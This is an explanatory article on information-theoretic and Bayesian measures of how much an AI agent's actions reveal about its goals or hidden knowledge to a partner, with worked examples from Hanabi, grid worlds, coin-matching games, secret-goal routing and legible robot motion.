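# Information-Theoretic Measures of How Much an AI Agent's Actions Tell a Human Partner

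## What the measures try to capture

People who work with an AI agent often have to judge what it knows or intends from its actions, because it doesn't explain them. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and signals, offers several ways to measure how much people learn from those actions. Much of the evidence about these measures comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. To see what there is to measure, suppose a player starts the game by pointing to one card in the partner's hand and saying that it is green. The partner now knows the card's colour and has to decide whether to play it.

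*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the card game Hanabi, in which a player is told that a card is green before the green stack has been started. Only a 1 can start a stack, and three of the ten green cards in the deck are 1s, so if the hint means only "green", playing the card will fail about seven times in ten. If the two players name a card's colour only when the card is ready to play, the same hint also means "play this", and the card must be the green 1. A hint's literal content is what it states under the rules, and a convention is a shared rule for reading more into it. A receiver who assumes a convention that the partner does not hold will probably waste the card, while one who misses a convention will hold back a card that would have scored. An AI agent may follow a convention of its own, which a human partner can discover only by watching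 it play.

### The rules of Hanabi

Two players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and each stack must run in order from 1 to 5. The deck has fifty cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards, facing the partner. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives.

On each turn a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. To give a hint, the player uses up a token, names one colour or one rank, and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. At least one card must match. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores a token. If a played card does not fit on its stack, the team loses a life, and losing the third life ends the game. Otherwise play stops when all the stacks are complete, or when the deck runs out and each player has taken one last turn. The team scores a point for every card it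 has played successfully, so a perfect score is 25. Under the strict rule, a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Some researchers let it keep its points, which makes their averages hard to compare with those computed under the strict rule.

The game became a standard test for AI after *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as one. Part of the paper's argument rests on how few hints are available. Of the fifty cards, the team wants to play 25, and about ten are still in the players' hands when the deck runs out, so at most fifteen discards can win back a token. With the eight tokens from the start and four from completed stacks, two players can give at most 27 hints in a game. That is too few to tell each other both the colour and the rank of every card they need, so good players have to convey more with a hint than it literally states. They also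 cannot communicate without affecting the game, since a hint uses up a turn and a token, and the partner sees every play and discard as well.

Hanabi's narrow communication channel is itself useful for studies with people. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) chose the game because it rules out talk, text and body language, any of which might affect a person's opinion of a machine. A computer can also work out the literal content of the hints exactly. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) use this to compare how often plays would be expected to fail on literal content alone with how often they do fail.

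### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random quantity. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

with the sum running over all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. With the natural logarithm in place of the base-2 logarithm the unit is the nat, and the fair coin comes to 0.69 nats.

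Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once somebody knows a second quantity Y:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y)

Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, but calls it wrongly one time in ten. A listener who knows this error rate started with one bit of uncertainty and now has 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

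I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. That is how much the call tells the listener about the coin.

Varied behaviour can be uninformative. If a caller ignores the coin and shouts "heads" or "tails" at random, the calls have a full bit of entropy but zero mutual information with the coin. If a caller always names the wrong side, the mutual information is one full bit, the same as for a caller who is always right, because anyone who knows the habit can work out how the coin landed. A listener who takes those calls at face value will be wrong every time. Mutual information measures what a listener could learn if they already knew how the signals work, and a real listener may not know.

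The same calculation applies to the green card. If we ignore the cards that the receiver can see in the partner's hand, an unknown card from a fresh deck has an entropy of 4.57 bits, 2.32 for its colour and 2.25 for its rank. The literal hint "green" removes the 2.32 bits. Under the convention that a colour hint means "playable", it removes all 4.57. The same action therefore carries about twice as much information for a receiver who shares the convention.

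### Carrying, reading and feeling

A measure may describe the information in an agent's actions, what a partner learns from them, or how the partner feels about the agent. The information in the actions depends on the agent and the situations it meets. Researchers can often compute it from records of play without involving a person; Siu and colleagues, for instance, calculated entropies from games between AI agents. What a partner learns also depends on the partner's assumptions, so the direct way to measure it is to examine the partner's guesses or choices. Legibility scores, which rate how quickly and confidently an observer could infer an agent's goal, use a model of the observer instead of a real partner.

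Measuring how people feel about an agent requires a questionnaire. Siu and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing" and "The bot is predictable". Researchers are still refining such scales. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), for example, draws on data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person and with two artificial agents. A questionnaire rating of "predictable" is the person's own judgment, which may not match a statistic about how regular the agent's actions are.

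Research on emergent communication studies the signals that AI agents develop among themselves. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which some message makes the receiver behave differently from how it would have behaved without one. Signalling can occur without listening. Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple payoff games with a message channel, and in one scenario the messages gave real information about what the sender would do next but had no effect on the other agent. The signalling was a by-product of the task and of how the agents' networks were built. Most of the measures that the team found in use at the time would have missed the lack of listening, because they assessed only the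 sender.

Positive listening has its own weakness when the receiver is a person, because someone may understand a hint perfectly and decide to do something else. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore widens the term to include a receiver who processes a message and then rejects it. This seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "understanding", but it is harder to observe because the receiver's next move no longer provides the evidence.

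A listener can also misread a signal. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models play a small game devised by Hu and colleagues. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off without losing points. The other, Bob, sees only the light and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair 5 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, consistently switched the light on for a cat. In one game the researchers describe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, saw the light on and guessed a dog. Each model had reasoned that its own rule was the usual or natural one.

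If cats and dogs are equally likely and Alice keeps to her rule, the light carries one bit about the animal, the most it could carry. Bob is also listening, because the light determines his guess, but the pair still loses 10 points. The case is like that of the caller who always names the wrong side, except that neither player here intends to mislead. No measure computed from Alice's behaviour alone could reveal the problem.

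Similarly, a team's score may not reflect how people feel about their AI partner. In 2021 Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play with two different AI partners. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred one partner on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. Although the group was small and most rated themselves as experienced players, the result shows that a measure that predicts the score may fail to predict which partner people prefer. A high value on a measure of how much information an agent's actions carry therefore does not guarantee that a partner will read them correctly or trust the agent. Whether it makes either more likely has to be tested.

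None of these measures requires looking inside the agent. Interpretability more often means explaining which parts of a neural network compute what, and what the numbers passing through them encode. A common tool for this is a probe, a small model trained to read information out of the network. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) locates the conventions in Hanabi play without a probe, using only the record of the games, so it can place human players and AI agents on a single scale. Success at one kind of interpretability does not guarantee success at the other. In the cat-and-dog game, the researchers could read both models' written reasoning and see precisely why they failed, but Bob could see only the light.

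### Agents and their partners

Most agents in this research are either rule-based or trained by reinforcement learning. Rule-based agents follow instructions that a programmer wrote, often after watching how people play. Reinforcement-learning agents start without such instructions and learn to score higher by trial and error over very many games.

Researchers report an agent's results in self-play, where its partner is a copy of itself, and in cross-play, where its partner is a different agent. Hu and colleagues reported in 2021, for example, that the learning agent SAD averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs of the same method. Agents from each run had learned their own arbitrary conventions, which partners from other runs could not interpret.

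Hu and colleagues' remedy was off-belief learning, which trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a player choosing at random had taken them, while expecting sensible play from then on. A random player has no reasons for its choices, so a green hint from one means only that the card is green. The resulting level-1 agent reads past actions almost entirely for their literal content. There is a small exception because a hint must match at least one card. The hand therefore affects which hints are legal, so even a random choice among them reveals a little extra information, as Fukushima and colleagues point out. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them, level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, and each step lets the agent infer more from a move.

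Level 1 scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play between training runs, so a pair can score well on literal content alone. Level 4 scored 24.10 and 23.76, respectively. The levels are convenient for testing a measure of informativeness because the agents learned by the same method and differ mainly in how much they infer from each other's actions beyond the literal content.

Cross-play between runs of one method is a weak test. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues tested reinforcement-learning agents whose training rewarded them for keeping their choices varied. These agents averaged 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 with agents from other runs, but 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows conventions human players have published.

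The same team had language models write Hanabi-playing programs. Those written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 with the bot. When the model also received a written description of the conventions, its programs averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. The bot stands in for people who have learned one system, and a casual player may read the same hints differently.

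## Theory: mutual information between an agent's actions and its hidden goal

An agent's moves can tell an observer about its goal, much as calling out a coin toss tells a listener how the coin landed. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) builds a measure on this idea. In each round of its task, a goal is chosen at random. One agent, Alice, knows the goal, and a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. In the simplest example, the possible goals are the two top corners of a five-by-five grid. Reaching the correct corner earns a point, and reaching the wrong one loses a point. The researchers wanted to make Alice more open or more secretive about her goal before she met Bob, so they needed a measure that did not depend on who Bob was.

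### Action information and state information

Let S be the state (in the grid, the square where Alice stands), A her action and G her goal. Action information is the mutual information between the action and the goal when the observer already knows the state:

I(A;G|S) = Σ p(s) I(A;G|S = s)

We compute the mutual information between Alice's action and her goal in each state, then average the results, giving more weight to the states she visits more often. The state matters because the same action can mean different things in different places. A step to the right may mean that Alice is heading for the right-hand goal in one square, but that she is going around an obstacle in another.

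State information, I(S;G), measures how much Alice's position, rather than her actions, reveals about her goal. It suits an observer who cannot see the agent's individual actions. Strouse and colleagues mention a robot whose actions are the torques on its joints, where a bystander sees the arm's position but not the torques. State information is harder to work with than action information because, during training, the researcher also has to count how often the agent visits each state under each goal.

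The two quantities add up:

I(S,A;G) = I(S;G) + I(A;G|S)

An observer who sees both the position and the action at a given moment therefore learns the sum of the information in the position and the action information. So low action information doesn't prove that an agent is hiding its goal. If Alice has entered a corridor that leads only to the left-hand goal, her further steps carry no action information because her position already reveals the goal.

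In these formulas, G can be a goal or any other hidden state, such as the identity of a card in Hanabi.

### Comparing the agent with its own habits

A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses each action in each state. Let π(a|s,g) be Alice's policy when her goal is g. An observer who knows how she behaves under every goal, but not which goal she has now, should expect a mixture of these policies:

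π₀(a|s) = Σ p(g|s) π(a|s,g)

Strouse and colleagues call this mixture the "base policy" and describe it as Alice's habit when she has no goal, though she never follows it.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P departs from another distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a)/Q(a)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the surprise of an event is defined as minus the logarithm of its probability, the KL divergence is the average extra surprise of somebody who expected Q when the truth was P.

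Action information turns out to be an average of such divergences. In a single state s, the mutual information is the entropy of Alice's actions minus the entropy that remains once we know her goal. The first entropy is −Σ π₀(a|s) log₂ π₀(a|s), summed over the actions. The second is −Σ p(g|s) π(a|s,g) log₂ π(a|s,g), summed over goals and actions. In the first expression we can replace the π₀ that stands outside the logarithm with the mixture that defines it. Both expressions then run over the same goals and actions with the same weights, and subtracting one from the other gives

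I(A;G|S = s) = Σ p(g|s) KL(π(·|s,g) ‖ π₀(·|s))

with the sum running over the goals. Averaging over the states gives I(A;G|S). In practice, a researcher can pick a goal at random, let the agent play, compute the divergence at every step and take the average over many rounds.

A single action can reveal much more about the goal than the average action does. Suppose Alice has one goal nine times in ten and another goal one time in ten, and uses a different action for each. Her policy for the rare goal diverges from the base policy by 3.32 bits, and her policy for the common goal by only 0.15 bits. The average, weighted by how often she has each goal, is 0.47 bits, which equals the initial uncertainty about the goal.

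Published values can depend on which probabilities are used to mix the policies. Strouse and colleagues use the goals' initial probabilities, p(g), instead of p(g|s). The two versions give the same value when Alice's position carries no information about her goal. Otherwise theirs is equal or higher, because the true mixture minimizes the average divergence. In the corridor, their version may attribute information to Alice's steps that her position already provided.

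### Why entropy is not enough

We can also write action information as a difference between two entropies:

I(A;G|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,G)

The first term is high if Alice's actions in a given state vary. The second is high if they vary even when her goal stays the same. An informative agent therefore acts differently for different goals and consistently for the same goal.

Suppose Alice can move in four directions from her current square, and her two possible goals are equally likely. The table compares five policies she might follow. Its last column gives the error rate of an ideal observer, who knows her policy exactly and makes the best possible guess about her goal from one move.

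| Alice's behaviour | Entropy of her actions | Entropy once the goal is known | Action information | Ideal observer's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes up | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| Goes left for one goal, right for the other | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% |
| Picks one of the four moves at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| Left or up at random for one goal, right or down for the other | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |
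| Goes left or right by goal, but the wrong way one time in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 10% |

An agent can vary its actions without revealing its goal, as the caller who shouts at random does. Two of the agents have an entropy of 2 bits, but one reveals her goal completely and the other hides it completely, so entropy alone cannot measure what actions reveal. Entropy is still an upper limit on the mutual information, because the second term is never negative. An agent whose actions hardly vary therefore cannot reveal much about its goal.

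Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the agent's path, which is different from how much the path reveals about the goal. In an example from *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), an agent crosses a grid of four rooms to reach a fixed target, and it maximises the entropy of its route so that an outsider cannot tell which room it will visit next. Because there is only one target, the route carries no information about the goal, however much it varies.

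### What an observer can infer

Mutual information limits what anybody can learn from Alice's behaviour. Bob sees some evidence X, which depends on the goal G, and makes a guess that depends on the goal only through X. The data-processing inequality, a standard result included in *Threshold Rates of Codes Ensembles* (2022), implies that the guess cannot have more mutual information with the goal than the evidence has, however well Bob reasons. It can have less if he reasons badly. If the evidence carries zero bits about the goal, he cannot do better than chance.

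Fano's inequality turns this limit into an error rate. If there are m possible goals and Bob guesses wrongly with probability e, then

H(G|X) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(m − 1)

where H₂(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* would be a natural place to look for variants, but the reasoning behind the basic form is short.

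Once Bob has guessed, we can describe the true goal to him in two steps. First we tell him whether he was right, which takes at most H₂(e) bits on average. If he was wrong, we also tell him which of the other m − 1 goals it is. His remaining uncertainty cannot exceed the average number of bits these two steps take. The 2019 guide recommends keeping the exact terms when there are only two possibilities, because the usual simplifications are too loose in that case.

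With two goals, the second term of Fano's inequality is zero. If Alice goes the wrong way 10% of the time, her action leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her goal, so no observer can guess it with an error rate below 10%. With eight equally likely goals and an action that gives one bit of information, two bits of uncertainty remain. The error rate then cannot fall below 37%, and it may be far higher. For example, if the action only narrows the eight goals to four, Bob will guess wrong 75% of the time.

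Information accumulates over several moves, but the amounts do not simply add. If the same unreliable Alice gives two independent signals, together they carry 0.74 bits, less than twice the 0.53 bits in one signal, because the second partly repeats the first. Bob's error rate stays at 10%, because a second signal that matches the first only makes him surer of the guess he would have made anyway, and one that conflicts leaves him guessing at random.

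A real partner may learn much less than the limit allows. One reason, which Strouse and colleagues raise, is limited computation. If Alice took an even number of steps before her first turn for one goal and an odd number for the other, her actions would carry a full bit about the goal, but a partner who didn't think to count the steps would learn none of it.

The other reason is that Bob may be wrong about Alice's policy. We can measure his gain as the average increase in the log probability he assigns to the true goal. If he knows her policy and reasons perfectly, the gain equals the mutual information. Otherwise, it equals the mutual information minus the average KL divergence of his beliefs from the correct ones. Suppose Alice's signals are right 90% of the time, but Bob thinks they are right only 60% of the time. He guesses her goal just as accurately as if he knew the true rate, but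 his confidence is too low, so he gains 0.20 bits instead of 0.53. If he instead thinks her signals are wrong 90% of the time, his gain is minus 2.0 bits, which is worse than if he had not watched her at all.

### Information and the partner's reward

Strouse and colleagues argue that, in a simple case with two goals, giving Bob more information is the same as giving him more reward. Bob earns a reward r for naming the right goal and nothing otherwise, so he names the one he thinks more likely. If he gives it probability p, his chance of error is 1 − p and his expected reward is pr. The entropy of his belief increases with his chance of error, so lowering his uncertainty raises his expected reward.

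This is correct for any single belief, but it can fail when we average over the different things Bob might see. For example, an Alice who reveals her goal 60% of the time by going left or right, and otherwise goes up whatever her goal is, conveys 0.6 bits. The Alice who goes the wrong way one time in ten conveys only 0.53 bits. Yet Bob names the right goal 80% of the time with the first Alice and 90% with the second, so the more informative agent can be the worse partner even when there are just two equally likely goals.

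The ranking also depends on the stakes. Suppose a wrong guess loses ten times as much as a right one earns, and Bob may decline to guess. He should always decline with the Alice who is sometimes wrong, because a 10% risk of error makes his expected loss larger than his expected gain. With the Alice who is sometimes clear, he can guess when she is clear and decline otherwise. Similarly, a Hanabi player may do better to hold back a doubtful card than to risk losing a life.

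For a given remaining entropy, the ideal observer's error can lie anywhere within a range. Fano's inequality gives the lower bound. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) lists a simple upper bound of half the remaining entropy in bits. With two goals and 0.47 bits remaining, the error is between 10% and 23%.

With many possible hidden states, the discrepancy between mutual information and an observer's chance of guessing correctly can be very large. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss an example by the computer scientist Smith in which a secret number has 65,536 equally likely values, or 16 bits. One system reveals the number completely if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise reveals only that it is not. Another always reveals the first three bits. The first system reveals less information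 on average, 2.17 bits compared with 3, but it lets an observer guess the whole number at least one time in eight, compared with one time in 8,192 for the second.

Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage, a measure based on guessing. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of correctly guessing the secret or anything that depends on the secret. The factor is 1.8 for the Alice who is sometimes wrong and 1.6 for the Alice who is sometimes clear, which matches the order of Bob's success rates. Like mutual information, maximal leakage has the weakness of assuming that the observer knows how the signals work.

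Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the link between mutual information and reward is more complicated with more than two goals, with other reward structures, or when the timing of the information matters. They defend mutual information as general preparation for many possible tasks. This is a reasonable argument for using it in training, as a bonus or penalty for revealing the goal, but a weaker one for using it to predict how well a particular partner will do.

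### The cost of signalling through useful actions

In the grid with two goals, Alice can reveal or hide her goal without taking a longer route. From the bottom row, she can walk sideways and then up, which reveals her goal at once, or up and then sideways, which hides it until the end. In many tasks, however, the most informative action is not the most useful one.

A penny-matching game from *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2006) shows how much this can lower a team's score. The paper studies repeated games in which a better-informed player can pass on information. In this game, somebody tosses a fair coin many times, and only Alice knows the results in advance. Before each toss, she and Bob guess heads or tails at the same moment, and they score a point only if both are right. They can agree on a strategy beforehand, but during the game they can communicate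 only through their guesses.

If Alice always names the correct side, each guess carries one bit about the current toss, but Bob sees it too late to use it. He is right half the time, so the pair wins half the tosses. To help him, Alice must sometimes use her guess to tell him about a later toss. For instance, she can use each odd-numbered guess to announce the next result. The pair then wins every even-numbered toss and, by luck, a quarter of the odd-numbered ones, which is 5/8 of all tosses on average.

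Finch (2014), in *Online Matching Coins*, describes a better strategy, which divides the tosses into blocks of three. Throughout each block, Bob names the side that will come up more often. In three blocks out of four, one toss goes the other way and Bob misses it. Alice's guess on that toss cannot score, so she uses it to tell Bob which side to name in the next block. If all three tosses come up the same, she has to use her last guess for the message, which is also the correct guess half the time. The average score is 17/24 per toss, or about 0.71.

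The best possible average is 0.81. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, derive this limit from a general condition. If X is the coin, A is Alice's guess and B is Bob's, a pattern of play is possible only if

H(A|X,B) ≥ I(X;B)

The right side measures how much Bob's guesses show he knows about the coin, all of which he must learn from Alice. The left side measures the freedom in Alice's guesses, meaning how much they still vary once we know the coin and Bob's guess. If Alice always tells the truth, she has no freedom left, so Bob can know nothing about the coin. In the best strategy, she names the wrong side in about one toss in eight, and Bob is right in about seven tosses out of eight instead of half. When Bob is wrong, Alice is equally likely to be right or wrong, because her guess then matters only as a message.

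Cuff and Zhao also found that the limit stays the same if Bob sees only Alice's guesses and not how the coin landed. They compare the game to bridge, where an opening bid of one club may give a partner information about the bidder's hand even if the bidder has no wish to play in clubs.

People communicate far less than the limit allows. In *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information* (García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, 2013), 180 students in Valencia played the game in pairs, over 55 tosses at a time. The best possible strategy averages about 45 points. Pairs who could not talk beforehand averaged 26.2, slightly less than the 27.5 they could expect if the informed player always told the truth and the other always named the same side. A few pairs did better when the informed player made what looked like deliberate mistakes and the other tried to interpret them.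 Pairs who could first chat online for three minutes averaged 31.9. Most of the first conversations in one session led only to an agreement to keep naming the same side, and only two of the 30 pairs planned to use mistakes as signals for what would follow.

### The time it takes to hide a goal

In other tasks, hiding the goal takes more effort than revealing it. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2017), in *Delay-Predictability Tradeoffs in Reaching a Secret Goal*, consider an agent who travels through a network to a secret destination. An adversary sees every move, knows the agent's strategy and may make one guess at the destination, before or when the agent arrives. Taking the shortest route may quickly rule out most other destinations. The agent can reveal less by wandering, but it then arrives later.

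Suppose every place in the network connects directly to every other. The agent can pick k places, including the real destination and k − 1 others chosen at random, and visit them in random order. Even an adversary who knows the list has at most a 1/k chance of guessing the destination. The agent reaches it after about k/2 steps on average. The adversary's uncertainty is log₂ k bits, so each extra bit doubles the average length of the journey.

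Tsitsiklis and Xu proved a similar result for any connected network. Let w be the average number of steps the agent is willing to take, and d the greatest distance between any two places. If all destinations are equally likely and w is larger than d, the lowest chance of discovery that the agent can guarantee lies between 1/(2w + 1) and 2/(w − d). For a network with d = 4 and an agent willing to take 24 steps on average, that is between 2% and 10%.

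The lower limit comes from a simple strategy for the adversary. If an agent takes w steps on average to arrive, there is some step at which it arrives with probability at least 1/(2w + 1). The adversary waits for that step and guesses the agent's location. For the upper limit, the agent picks a stretch of path that includes the destination, walks to the start of that stretch and follows it. The possible stretches come from sliding a window along a loop that visits every place in the network. Each place lies on many different stretches, so an adversary who knows the stretch learns little about where on it the destination is.

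The result depends on the agent fully controlling its movements. In *Anonymous Stochastic Routing*, Erturk and Xu (2019) add random slips that sometimes take the agent to a neighbouring place it did not choose. Slips do not help the agent hide if the adversary can tell them apart from deliberate moves. An agent that sticks to a planned route must keep returning to it after slips, which multiplies the delay. Erturk and Xu's better strategies make slips and deliberate moves look alike, and the slips then add only a limited delay.

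All these limits concern an observer who can watch until the agent finishes. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, in *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*, study a defender who must identify an attacker's target in time to protect it. A correct answer may also come too late for a partner who has to act before the agent reaches its goal.

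## Theory: scores that model what an observer infers

Mutual information measures how much an observer could learn from an agent's actions if they knew how it behaves under every goal. A person who has just met a robot does not know this, but still expects, for instance, that it won't take a detour for no reason. Roboticists have built a different kind of measure on such expectations. They assume an observer who updates beliefs about the robot's goal by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed movement under that goal. They then score a movement by the probability this observer would assign to the true goal after seeing it.

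### An observer who expects efficient motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two inferences that people make about a moving robot. Someone who knows the robot's goal expects a certain movement, and motion is predictable if it matches that expectation. Motion is legible if someone who sees only the movement can infer the goal quickly and confidently. The paper's experiments supported its prediction that the two properties can conflict.

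Dragan and Srinivasa set out the mathematics later that year in *Generating Legible Motion*. Each path ξ has a cost C(ξ), such as its length or the effort it takes. The observer thinks the robot is probably being efficient, so the probability they assign to a path falls exponentially as its cost rises. The predictability score is exp(−C(ξ)), which is highest for the lowest-cost path to the goal.

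Now suppose the robot has started at S and reached Q, and the observer doesn't know where it is going. Let V_G(Q) be the cost of the cheapest path from Q to a goal G. The probability of that goal is then

P(G|S→Q) ∝ P(G) exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The numerator depends on the total cost of reaching G by way of the path so far, and the denominator on the cost of going there directly from the start. A goal loses probability if the robot's path would be a wasteful way to reach it. The cost already spent, C(S→Q), is the same for every goal, so it cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to one. This leaves

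P(G|S→Q) ∝ P(G) exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

In other words, the observer compares how much closer the robot has come to each goal.

The legibility score follows the probability of the true goal, G*, along the whole path:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G*|S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is usually T − t, where T is the total time, so that early moments count most. A path that makes the goal clear only at the end gets a low score.

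### Reaching for one of two objects

Suppose a robot's hand starts at the edge of a table, and two objects stand 80 cm ahead of it, one 20 cm to the right of centre and the other 20 cm to the left. The robot wants the right-hand object, the observer initially considers both equally likely, and each 10 cm of movement carries a penalty of one unit. The most predictable path is the straight line to the object, which is 82 cm long. The hand could also move diagonally, 20 cm forward and 20 cm to the right, until it is directly in front of the object, and then go straight ahead, for a total of 88 cm.

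The table gives the probability that the observer assigns to the right-hand object at three points. The score in the last row weights these points 3:2:1, in proportion to T − t.

| Distance forward | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 58% | 77% |
| 40 cm | 71% | 84% |
| 60 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Legibility score | 0.67 | 0.82 |

An observer who knew the goal would consider the straight path 1.8 times as likely as the longer one. The straight path is therefore more predictable, but the longer path is more legible because it makes less progress towards the wrong object.

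The conflict depends on the layout. Dragan and Srinivasa found that objects closer together call for more exaggeration, since the direct path gives an observer less evidence about which one is the target. When the target is the middle of three objects in a row, the most legible path is the direct one, because a swing to either side would suggest an outer object. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, describe another case in which the conflict disappears. In a corridor, moving towards one end would be inefficient for a robot heading to the other, so the predictable path is also the most legible.

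### From movements to decisions

Many agents choose among separate actions instead of tracing a path through space. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision problem, or MDP. An agent in state x takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on x and a. Faria, Melo and Paiva extended legibility to MDPs in *Guess what I'm doing* (2022). In their framework, the policy-legible MDP or PoLMDP, each possible goal n has its own reward function r_n. An agent with goal n earns a legible reward for each action, equal to the probability of its goal given that action:

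r_leg(x,a) = P(r_n|x,a) = P(x,a|r_n) P(r_n) / Σ P(x,a|r_m) P(r_m)

with the sum running over all the goals m. The observer in this formula looks only at the current state and action. That keeps the calculation manageable, but it ignores whatever the agent's earlier actions revealed.

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) shortens the formula to P(x,a|r_n) when all goals are equally likely. Taken literally, the short form no longer compares goals. With two possible goals, an action with probability 0.9 under both would score 0.9, even though it doesn't help an observer tell them apart. The full formula gives it 0.5. An action with probability 0.3 under the true goal and 0.03 under the other would score only 0.3, while the full formula gives it 0.91, the probability of the true goal once the observer has seen the action.

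The 2025 paper tests legible behaviour in teams of two simulated agents. The leader knows the order in which the team must collect items, and the follower has to infer the next item from the leader's moves. In a foraging task, both agents must reach an item to pick it up. When the leader was legible instead of merely efficient, the follower identified the next item up to one step sooner on small grids and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on grids at least ten squares wide. The team finished significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes.

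In another task, two hunters chased seven prey. On a 10-by-10 grid, a legible leader shortened the average hunt from about 113 steps to 90. On a 15-by-15 grid, the follower again identified the next target sooner, but the hunt took about 135 steps whether the leader was legible or efficient. Faria and colleagues suggest that an efficient leader's direct pursuit gives the prey less chance to cluster, which makes up for its less informative moves. The follower in these tests infers goals by Bayes' rule, so it is much closer to the assumed observer than a person might be.

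Around 2021, Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* applied the idea to plans, such as a sequence of actions for stacking blocks or delivering parcels. The observer rates each goal by a ratio R, which is the effort required by the most efficient plan for that goal divided by the effort required by the most efficient plan for the same goal that includes the actions seen so far. R is 1 if those actions fit an efficient plan and lower if they waste effort. The probability of the actions under a goal is proportional to exp(R/τ), where a small τ describes an observer who expects strict efficiency. Ordinary planning software can find both plans.

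The program generates up to 200 plans that reach the true goal and averages each plan's legibility over all its opening stretches. It then subtracts a penalty for length and picks the plan with the highest score. With no penalty, the results varied widely across the nine types of task. In a campus task, the chosen plans were 1.3 times as legible as the shortest ones and 10% longer. In the block-stacking task, they were 2.4 times as legible but more than six times as long, because the agent could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions. A strong penalty brought the plans back to their shortest length and removed the gain in legibility.

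### A log-ratio computed by hand

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, score actions one at a time, so a robot can compute the scores while it is moving. They study robot arms that a person with a motor impairment steers with a joystick while the robot helps. The hidden state is the robot's belief about which object the person wants. If the person can see that the robot has inferred the right object, they can let go of the joystick.

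Let θ* be the object that the robot thinks the person wants, and let π(a|s,θ) be the probability that a person heading for object θ would make the move a in state s. The score is

L(a) = ln π(a|s,θ*) − ln max π(a|s,θ)

where the maximum is over all the other objects. It is positive if the move suits θ* better than any rival, zero if it suits the best rival equally well, and negative if it suits a rival better. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the progress the move makes towards the object, minus a penalty for effort.

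In the reaching example, if the hand's first move is 10 cm straight toward the right-hand object, it comes 10 cm closer to that object and 8.7 cm closer to the other. We set β to 5 per 10 cm of progress. The effort penalty is the same for both objects, so it cancels. The constants that make the probabilities add up to one also cancel if the available moves are as symmetrical as the objects. L is therefore 5 × (1.00 − 0.87), or about 0.7 nats, so the move is almost twice as likely for someone who wants the right-hand object as for someone who wants the other.

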